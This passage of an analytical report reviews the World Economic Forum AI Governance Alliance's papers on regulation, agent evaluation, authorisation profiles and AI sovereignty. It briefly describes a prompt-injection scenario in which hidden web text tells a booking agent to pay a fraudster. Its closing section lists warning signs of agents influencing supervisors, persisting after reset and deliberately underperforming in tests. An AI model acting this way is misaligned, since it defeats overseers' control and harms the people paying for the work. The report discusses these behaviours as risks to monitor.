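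The examples are all encouraging. At the payments company Brex, for instance, an assistant fully handled the expense paperwork for 51% of card swipes. Many of these results come from the companies' own announcements, and readers would have learned more about when to stop from a few examples of failure.

### Rules across borders and access for poorer countries

The third paper, on international governance, compares four ways to regulate AI. The World Economic Forum cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulation based on risk, and China's measures on generative AI as an example of detailed rules. Canada's voluntary code sets out principles for companies to interpret, while Japan's guidelines focus on outcomes. Detailed rules are easier to enforce consistently but can be rigid and costly. Principles are more adaptable, but companies may interpret them differently.

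The Forum does not choose between these approaches, and it takes no side on open models or on whether to prioritise present or future harms. It mainly advises countries to make their rules and technical standards compatible, so that a company does not face different demands in each market. It also favours flexible methods such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision.

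The paper is more direct about poorer countries, citing a 2023 study in which 114 of 193 countries, nearly all in the Global South, had no national AI strategy. Africa accounted for 2.4% of work on AI policy, compared with 46% for China, the EU and North America together. Poorer countries also lack computing power, training data in their own languages, and specialists. The Forum warns that they could become only consumers of AI or sources of cheap digital labour, and calls for them to take part in governing it.

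A minister could use these facts to argue for a larger role, but the paper contains no target for computing power and no commitment to pay for it. World Economic Forum (2024), the press release for the three papers, called for public-private partnerships to widen access but gave no sum or deadline.

### The October 2024 report

Nine months later, the alliance published a longer guide for governments, the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024). Accenture was the knowledge partner, and the working group had more than 110 members. The report's three pillars are "harness past", "build present" and "plan future".

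The first pillar asks governments to examine their existing laws before they write new ones. The Forum describes gaps and uncertainties in four areas:

- Privacy: it may be unclear what legal basis a company has for training a model on people's data, and the model may later disclose some of it.
- Copyright: some countries let researchers copy protected works to analyse them, but it is often unclear whether this covers training generative AI.
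- Consumer protection and liability: it is hard to call a general-purpose model defective when it has no specific purpose until somebody applies it.
- Competition: a few companies may control the computing power and data that their rivals need.

Laws can also conflict. For example, privacy law requires a bank to collect as little personal data as it can, but rules against money laundering require it to investigate its customers thoroughly.

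The Forum is firmer about which questions governments should settle than about how to settle them. On copyright, it urges them to clarify whether developers may train on protected works. It gives the case for paying creators and the developers' case against, but doesn't choose between them. This is unsurprising because the group included Google, Meta and Amazon as well as civil liberties organizations, though it leaves the hardest part of the decision to governments.

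In the hospital example, a patient harmed by a false summary might blame the technology company or the hospital. The Forum advises governments to issue general guidance on responsibility but have each case decided on its facts, including how much control and money each party had. It also advises them to require companies to make outputs traceable to their origins. Before creating an AI agency, it says, governments should check whether existing regulators could do the job with more staff or better coordination. It cites Britain, where four regulators work together on digital matters.

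Under the second pillar, governments should use money as well as law. They could offer tax incentives for responsible AI, favour it in public purchasing, and give universities access to computing power. They should also fund civil society groups to assess AI's effects, and include them in task forces from the start. The Forum recommends "sectoral parity" in discussions, though AIGA's own steering committee lacks it. The report's working group was more mixed, and included members from the Mozilla Foundation and the Center for AI Safety.

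The third pillar is preparation. Governments should train officials, hire specialists and watch for new abilities in AI, including systems of several agents working together. They should rehearse different scenarios, as Finland and Dubai do, and review the effects of their regulations. The Forum also wants countries to cooperate on standards, safety research, prohibitions and definitions of risk, and to share knowledge and computing power. It calls for treaties or other agreements banning certain forms of generative AI, but doesn't say which ones.

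A ministry could turn the first pillar into a programme of work, and a parliament could check whether the ministry had reviewed the laws, given each regulator a clear role and published rules for its own use of AI. Much of the rest is advice to "consider" or "examine" something, which governments can do without changing anything.

### Who has used this advice?

There is little public evidence that anyone outside the Forum has used the alliance's recommendations. The Forum itself promoted its own Presidio AI Framework in October 2024, listing it with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, among those that governments should assess and encourage companies to adopt. Ministers from the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, who both sit on the alliance's steering committee, praised the alliance in the Forum's January release, but neither named a recommendation that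 their government had carried out.

The influence of these documents would be hard to detect from behaviour alone, because they collect many practices that already existed. Robinson told the World Economic Forum's November summit that OpenAI had already promised to red-team each major new model and report on its risks, as part of voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. That was two months before the Presidio AI Framework came out, so the alliance may not be the reason a company red-teams its models today. Better evidence would be a regulator that cites one of the papers in its rules, or a company that changes its procedures after using one. British departments tried out the procurement guidelines, but the January papers and the October report came with no account of a trial.

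## What has the alliance published on AI agents, business adoption and AI sovereignty?

In its October 2024 report, the alliance told governments to prepare for systems of several AI agents working together. Two months later, it published the first of three reports on agents, all written with the consultancy Capgemini. That report, the World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2024), defines AI agents as autonomous systems that can sense, learn and act on their environments.

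The later reports are mainly about agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The model chooses the next step, and the surrounding software lets it use tools such as a calendar, a database or a payment service. Like a chatbot, an agent can give a traveller the wrong departure time, but it can also buy the wrong ticket.

### How to check an agent

The second report, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, came out on 27 November 2025 and is for organisations that want to use agents. The Forum argued that they needed guidance because 82% of executives in a 2024 Capgemini survey planned to adopt agents within three years. Capgemini has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figure measures plans rather than use.

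The Forum sets out four steps: classify the agent, evaluate it, assess the risks and choose safeguards to match. *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025) compares this to hiring an employee, who also needs a defined role and supervision.

An organisation first describes the agent in seven ways:

- Function: what does it do?
- Role: is it a specialist or a generalist?
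- Predictability: does the same input always produce the same result?
- Autonomy: how far does it decide for itself how to reach a goal?
- Authority: what does it have permission to do, from reading files to controlling a whole system?
- Use case: in what field does it work?
- Environment: are its surroundings simple and stable, or complex and changing?

The distinction between autonomy and authority is the most useful part. An agent could plan a whole trip without help but lack permission to buy anything. The World Economic Forum treats both as choices for the organisation, so a company worried about a very capable agent can restrict its permissions without reducing its capability.

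The second step is to measure how well the agent works in realistic conditions. Public benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real software problems, rarely capture unclear goals or changing routines. The Forum suggests measuring how often the agent completes its task, how long it takes, what kinds of errors it makes and whether its users trust it. Testing starts in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where mistakes do no damage. The agent then does real work under close monitoring, and goes into full use only once it has proved reliable.

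Risk assessment has five stages. The organisation defines the context and how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how serious each problem is. It then compares those estimates with its limits and decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk. The Forum concedes that setting clear limits "remains a central challenge".

Finally, the organisation chooses safeguards. Every agent should have the least access it needs, a unique identity, a log of its actions, legal checks and a plan for people to take over. For riskier work, the Forum recommends a "human in the loop", who approves each decision, while in more predictable settings a "human on the loop" can watch and intervene. The Forum lists the minimum safeguards in detail but describes the higher levels, including those for the most powerful agents, only in general terms.

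### An illustration: an agent that books travel

The Forum mentions travel booking only in passing, so the details of this example are invented. An engineering firm wants an agent to book and pay for about 1,000 business trips a year. The agent is a specialist with fairly high autonomy. It is unpredictable because the same request may produce different bookings. It has high authority because it spends money, and its environment is complex because prices change and the firm doesn't control the booking sites.

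Staff give the agent 200 old trip requests in a sandbox, with a fake payment card, and compare its bookings with the ones people made. It gets 188 right. Of the other 12, nine are too expensive and three are for the wrong city, such as San José in Costa Rica instead of San Jose in California.

If that error rate holds, the agent will send people to the wrong city about 15 times a year (3 ÷ 200 × 1,000). At €600 per wasted ticket, the expected loss is €9,000 a year. The firm also considers a rarer problem that the old requests could not reveal. A website could contain hidden text that instructs the agent to pay a fraudster, which is an example of prompt injection. A single case could cost far more than a year of wrong tickets.

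The firm decides it can accept some expensive fares, but not fraud or bookings to the wrong city. It lets the agent read calendars but not emails, and gives it a card that works only with approved sellers. At first, an employee approves every booking. After six good months, the agent may buy refundable tickets under €300 on its own while staff watch for alerts, but it still needs approval for everything else.

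The four steps helped the firm find the dangerous errors before it gave the agent a real card. But the firm had to choose the €300 limit and the six months itself, a weakness this guidance shares with the Presidio AI Framework.

### Written permission for each agent

The third report, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026), turns this advice into a document that managers have to sign, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Each profile records one agent's permissions in one workflow, so an organisation that uses the same agent for two jobs would write two profiles. The Forum proposed the ACAP because, according to the report, organisations could often describe what an agent was able to do but had no consistent way to decide what it was allowed to do.

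The profile has seven sections. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

| Section | What it records | The travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose and limits | Books business trips, not holidays |
| B. Operating context | Users, systems, data and countries | Staff calendars, passport details, approved booking sites |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Actions it may take, may take with approval, or may never take | Buys refundable tickets under €300; asks about others; never changes its card details |
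| D. Controls and enforcement | How technology enforces the limits | The card declines payments that break the rules |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and what the agent must achieve to get more authority | Results from the 200 requests; the score needed for a higher limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens in use | Every purchase, error and software update |
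| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved it, and when they must review it | Travel manager and finance director, every six months |

The organisation fills in the profile as it designs, deploys and monitors the agent, and each phase ends with a check that the required sections are complete. Giving the agent a new tool or a wider role can trigger a new approval. When the organisation retires the agent, it must cancel the agent's access and hand its tasks to someone else.

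The playbook also includes a test for whether to use an agent. An agent is suitable if people can define success without specifying every step. If they can write out all the steps in advance, ordinary automation will be safer and easier to maintain.

Another addition is a rule for agents that give each other work. An agent can't pass on authority that it lacks, so the second agent may do only what both have permission to do. If the travel agent has a €300 limit and calls on a payment agent with a €5,000 limit, the limit for that job is €300. The Forum warns that a group of agents can still break a policy together, even when each has passed its own tests.

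The Forum also writes more frankly here about the limits of human supervision. People get tired, tend to defer to the machine, and may not understand its reasoning or keep up with its speed. If they have to approve actions often, they can start doing so out of habit. The Forum suggests saving human review for important actions, rotating the reviewers, and testing them with cases where the right answer is known. It also wants software to enforce the limits, for example by declining a card payment, because software doesn't get tired.

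ACAP is the most practical thing AIGA has produced on governance. An auditor could compare a profile with the agent's logs to see whether the company had kept to it. The Forum says the profile could also help document human oversight under the European Union's AI Act. But the company that wants to use the agent sets the limits and approves the profile, and it doesn't have to show the profile to anyone outside.

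The Forum calls ACAP an early contribution and does not describe any company trying it. The design consultancy frog promoted the November 2025 report in *Rewriting the Playbook for Agentic AI*, but frog describes the ideas as its own work, so this is not independent use.

### Responsible AI in companies

AIGA's guidance for companies on AI in general is the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), which it published that September with Accenture. It rests on a survey of 1,500 companies by Accenture and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which placed each company at one of four stages:

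| Stage | 2024 (1,000 companies) | 2025 (1,500 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Occasional efforts without a system | 8% | 14% |
| 2. A strategy, but little practice | 78% | 67% |
| 3. Systematic measures, but little anticipation of risks | 14% | 19% |
| 4. Full practice, including risks among suppliers and partners | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The Forum emphasises that 81% of companies were in the first two stages in 2025 and that the share at stage 3 had grown. It does not discuss the share at stage 1, which grew more. The sample also grew by half, so a different mix of companies may explain part of both changes. Two-thirds of the 2025 sample came from North America and Europe. In North America, 14% of companies had reached stage 3, compared with 32% at stage 3 or 4 in Latin America, though the Latin American group had only 104 companies.

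Accenture defined the stages using its own method, and it sells help with reaching the higher ones. Still, few people would be surprised that companies find it easier to write a policy than to apply it.

The playbook has nine "plays" for companies:

- Make responsible AI part of the business strategy, with support from the board.
- Set common rules for data across the company.
- Plan for failures of important systems and for changes in the law.
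- Appoint a senior person to govern AI, and separate the people who build it from those who check it.
- Adapt general risk frameworks to the company's own work.
- Keep a list of all AI uses, and prepare for incidents.
- Design products with misuse and failure in mind.
- Use software to monitor AI, with people still in charge.
- Train staff, and help those whose jobs will change.

Each play also has actions for governments. The Forum wants governments to protect whistleblowers and to ban workplace surveillance that deters staff from acting collectively, which goes further than one might expect from an alliance with no union on its steering committee.

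The case studies show that some companies already do these things. Infosys, an Indian technology company, applies the strictest AI rules it faces anywhere to all its operations. Workday, which makes HR software, mapped its controls to the American NIST framework. But one case study, about Accenture's marketing department using the company's own AI platform, reads like an advertisement.

The World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025) argues for responsible AI partly on commercial grounds, saying that responsible companies will earn trust and outpace their competitors. The Forum believes that most companies understand why they should act and only need to know how, which was also the argument for GAIA. Yet its playbook lists pressure for quick returns as a reason companies sacrifice ethical safeguards.

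In the playbook, the Forum also concedes that voluntary commitments alone are "insufficient" and that outsiders need ways to check them, such as standard reports. In 2025 the G7 and the OECD added a reporting system to the G7's code for AI developers, but companies' first reports varied in detail and were hard to compare. AIGA's own advice is weaker than the G7 code in this respect, because members do not even promise to follow it.

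### AI sovereignty and digital embassies

The alliance has also advised governments on how much of their AI to own. In January 2026 it published *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* with the consultancy Bain, which has a seat on AIGA's steering committee. The Forum defines AI sovereignty as a country's ability to shape, use and govern AI according to its own values.

The January report mainly argues that most countries cannot get this control by building everything themselves. The investment required is so large that only the United States and China come close to owning the full range of technology. Other countries should therefore choose what to own and where to rely on trusted partners. The World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* describes five types of country in the study, each with a different starting point and route.

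The World Economic Forum's May 2026 sequel, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, gives good reasons to doubt that countries can be self-sufficient. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced method of printing chips, and one Taiwanese company makes over 90% of advanced AI chips. A country could own every data centre on its soil and still depend on both. Most countries will therefore mix the two approaches, as Singapore does by running over 70% of its eligible government systems on commercial cloud services while paying for a national supercomputer.

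The Forum proposes "digital embassies" for countries that lack the land, power or money for large data centres. A guest country would keep data and run AI in a secure space inside a host country, but the guest's law would govern the data.

Estonia set the precedent in 2017, ten years after it suffered large cyberattacks, by signing an agreement to keep copies of essential government records in Luxembourg under Estonian control. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

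ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) reported that the Forum's new framework has five dimensions and gives governments a common reference for digital embassy agreements. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, a Malaysian minister and a Swiss state secretary had already discussed a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" at a Davos session in January. The original Vienna Convention protects ordinary embassies.

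Unlike the Vienna Convention, which binds the states that have joined it, the Forum's framework is not binding, so the guest's law applies only if the host agrees and keeps its word. The host also controls the electricity and the cables. The September playbook describes a law announced in Saudi Arabia in 2025 for hosting foreign data, under which the Saudi government could end any arrangement for reasons of security, sovereignty or diplomacy, after a transition period. A backup of government records could probably survive this, but it would be much harder to quickly find another host for the AI systems that run a country's public services.

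There is no clear sign yet that any government has signed an agreement based on the framework. The cloud data company Snowflake distributes the paper to its customers, which shows that people in the industry find it useful at least for marketing.

### MINDS

MINDS (Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel and Deployable Solutions) is the workstream that recognises successful AI projects. The World Economic Forum announced it at Davos in January 2025, in *Advancing AI Transformation* (2025), as a way to find and spread AI projects that address global challenges.

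Organisations apply, and the Forum selects a cohort. It chose 18 solutions from hundreds of applicants for the first cohort. The criteria in the name are broad, and the Forum doesn't explain in its summaries of the programme how it scored applicants against them. It describes the winners as creating "measurable impact" but gives no measurements alongside that description.

The World Economic Forum's *Proof over Promise*, written with Accenture and published in January 2026, draws lessons from the applicants and interviews. It recommends using AI across the whole organisation, redesigning jobs around it, improving data, modernising technology and building in responsible practices. This is sensible advice, but a study of winners can't show that these habits caused their success, because failed projects may have had the same habits. The Forum could test this by comparing the winners with the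 hundreds of applicants it turned down.

### From governance to adoption?

AIGA's own list of reports offers a way to check whether its interests have changed. It has 19 entries, counting each series as one. Some reports fit more than one category, so this table sorts them by main subject.

| Period | Governance and responsible AI | Business adoption | National AI strategy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
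| June 2023 to October 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| January to June 2026 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The alliance's publications have shifted away from governance. Its only 2026 report mainly about governance is the playbook on authorising agents, while the two newest, both from June, are about reorganising Asian economies and companies around AI. The alliance's publication list had nothing newer in mid-November 2026.

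The table makes the contrast look slightly stronger than it is. The first series, from January 2024, included a paper on how businesses could profit from generative AI, and two of the early entries came from the Forum's Global Future Councils, not from AIGA. But the single adoption entry for 2025 is a series of papers on different industries.

One defence of the change is that guidance on adoption is a form of governance. Laws are general, and the organisation that uses an AI system makes most of the decisions about what the system may do. A firm that requires an agent to get approval before spending more than €300 is governing that agent, probably more closely than any regulator will. The World Economic Forum seems to see its work this way, since it says the alliance "drives the global adoption" of transparent and accountable AI.

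This is a fair description of the agent reports and the responsible AI playbook, which tell companies to limit, test and sometimes avoid AI. It is much less convincing for MINDS or for reports on new business models, where responsible practice is one recommendation among several. Even the best adoption guidance leaves a gap, because companies mostly weigh risks to themselves and their customers. Someone who loses a job to an agent, or whose loan application an agent wrongly rejects, has no role in the approval process unless the law or the company gives them one.

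### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The two *AI Agents in Action* reports and the responsible AI playbook do not address catastrophic risk, such as AI helping someone make a pandemic pathogen, or humanity losing control of AI. The November 2025 report does warn that agents may pursue the wrong goals and that failures could spread through networks of agents. It suggests using some agents to audit others, but adds that people could come to rely on this too much.

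The May 2026 playbook comes closer, telling companies to watch for agents that collect unusual data or passwords, try to influence what their supervisors see, persist after a reset, or deliberately do badly in tests. The Forum calls these "early warning signs, not edge cases" and wants companies to contain the agent and investigate at once.

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI look for the same behaviour. But the Forum treats it as a problem for one company to solve by pausing the agent, removing its access or shutting it down. It doesn't explain what to do if an agent has copied itself outside the company's systems, or when to warn others who use the same model.

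This may be because the intended readers are companies that buy agents, which have little say in how developers train the underlying models. Lack of expertise doesn't explain it, since contributors to the November 2025 report included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, two organisations that study extreme risks. AIGA could have asked the same people to write a companion guide for developers.
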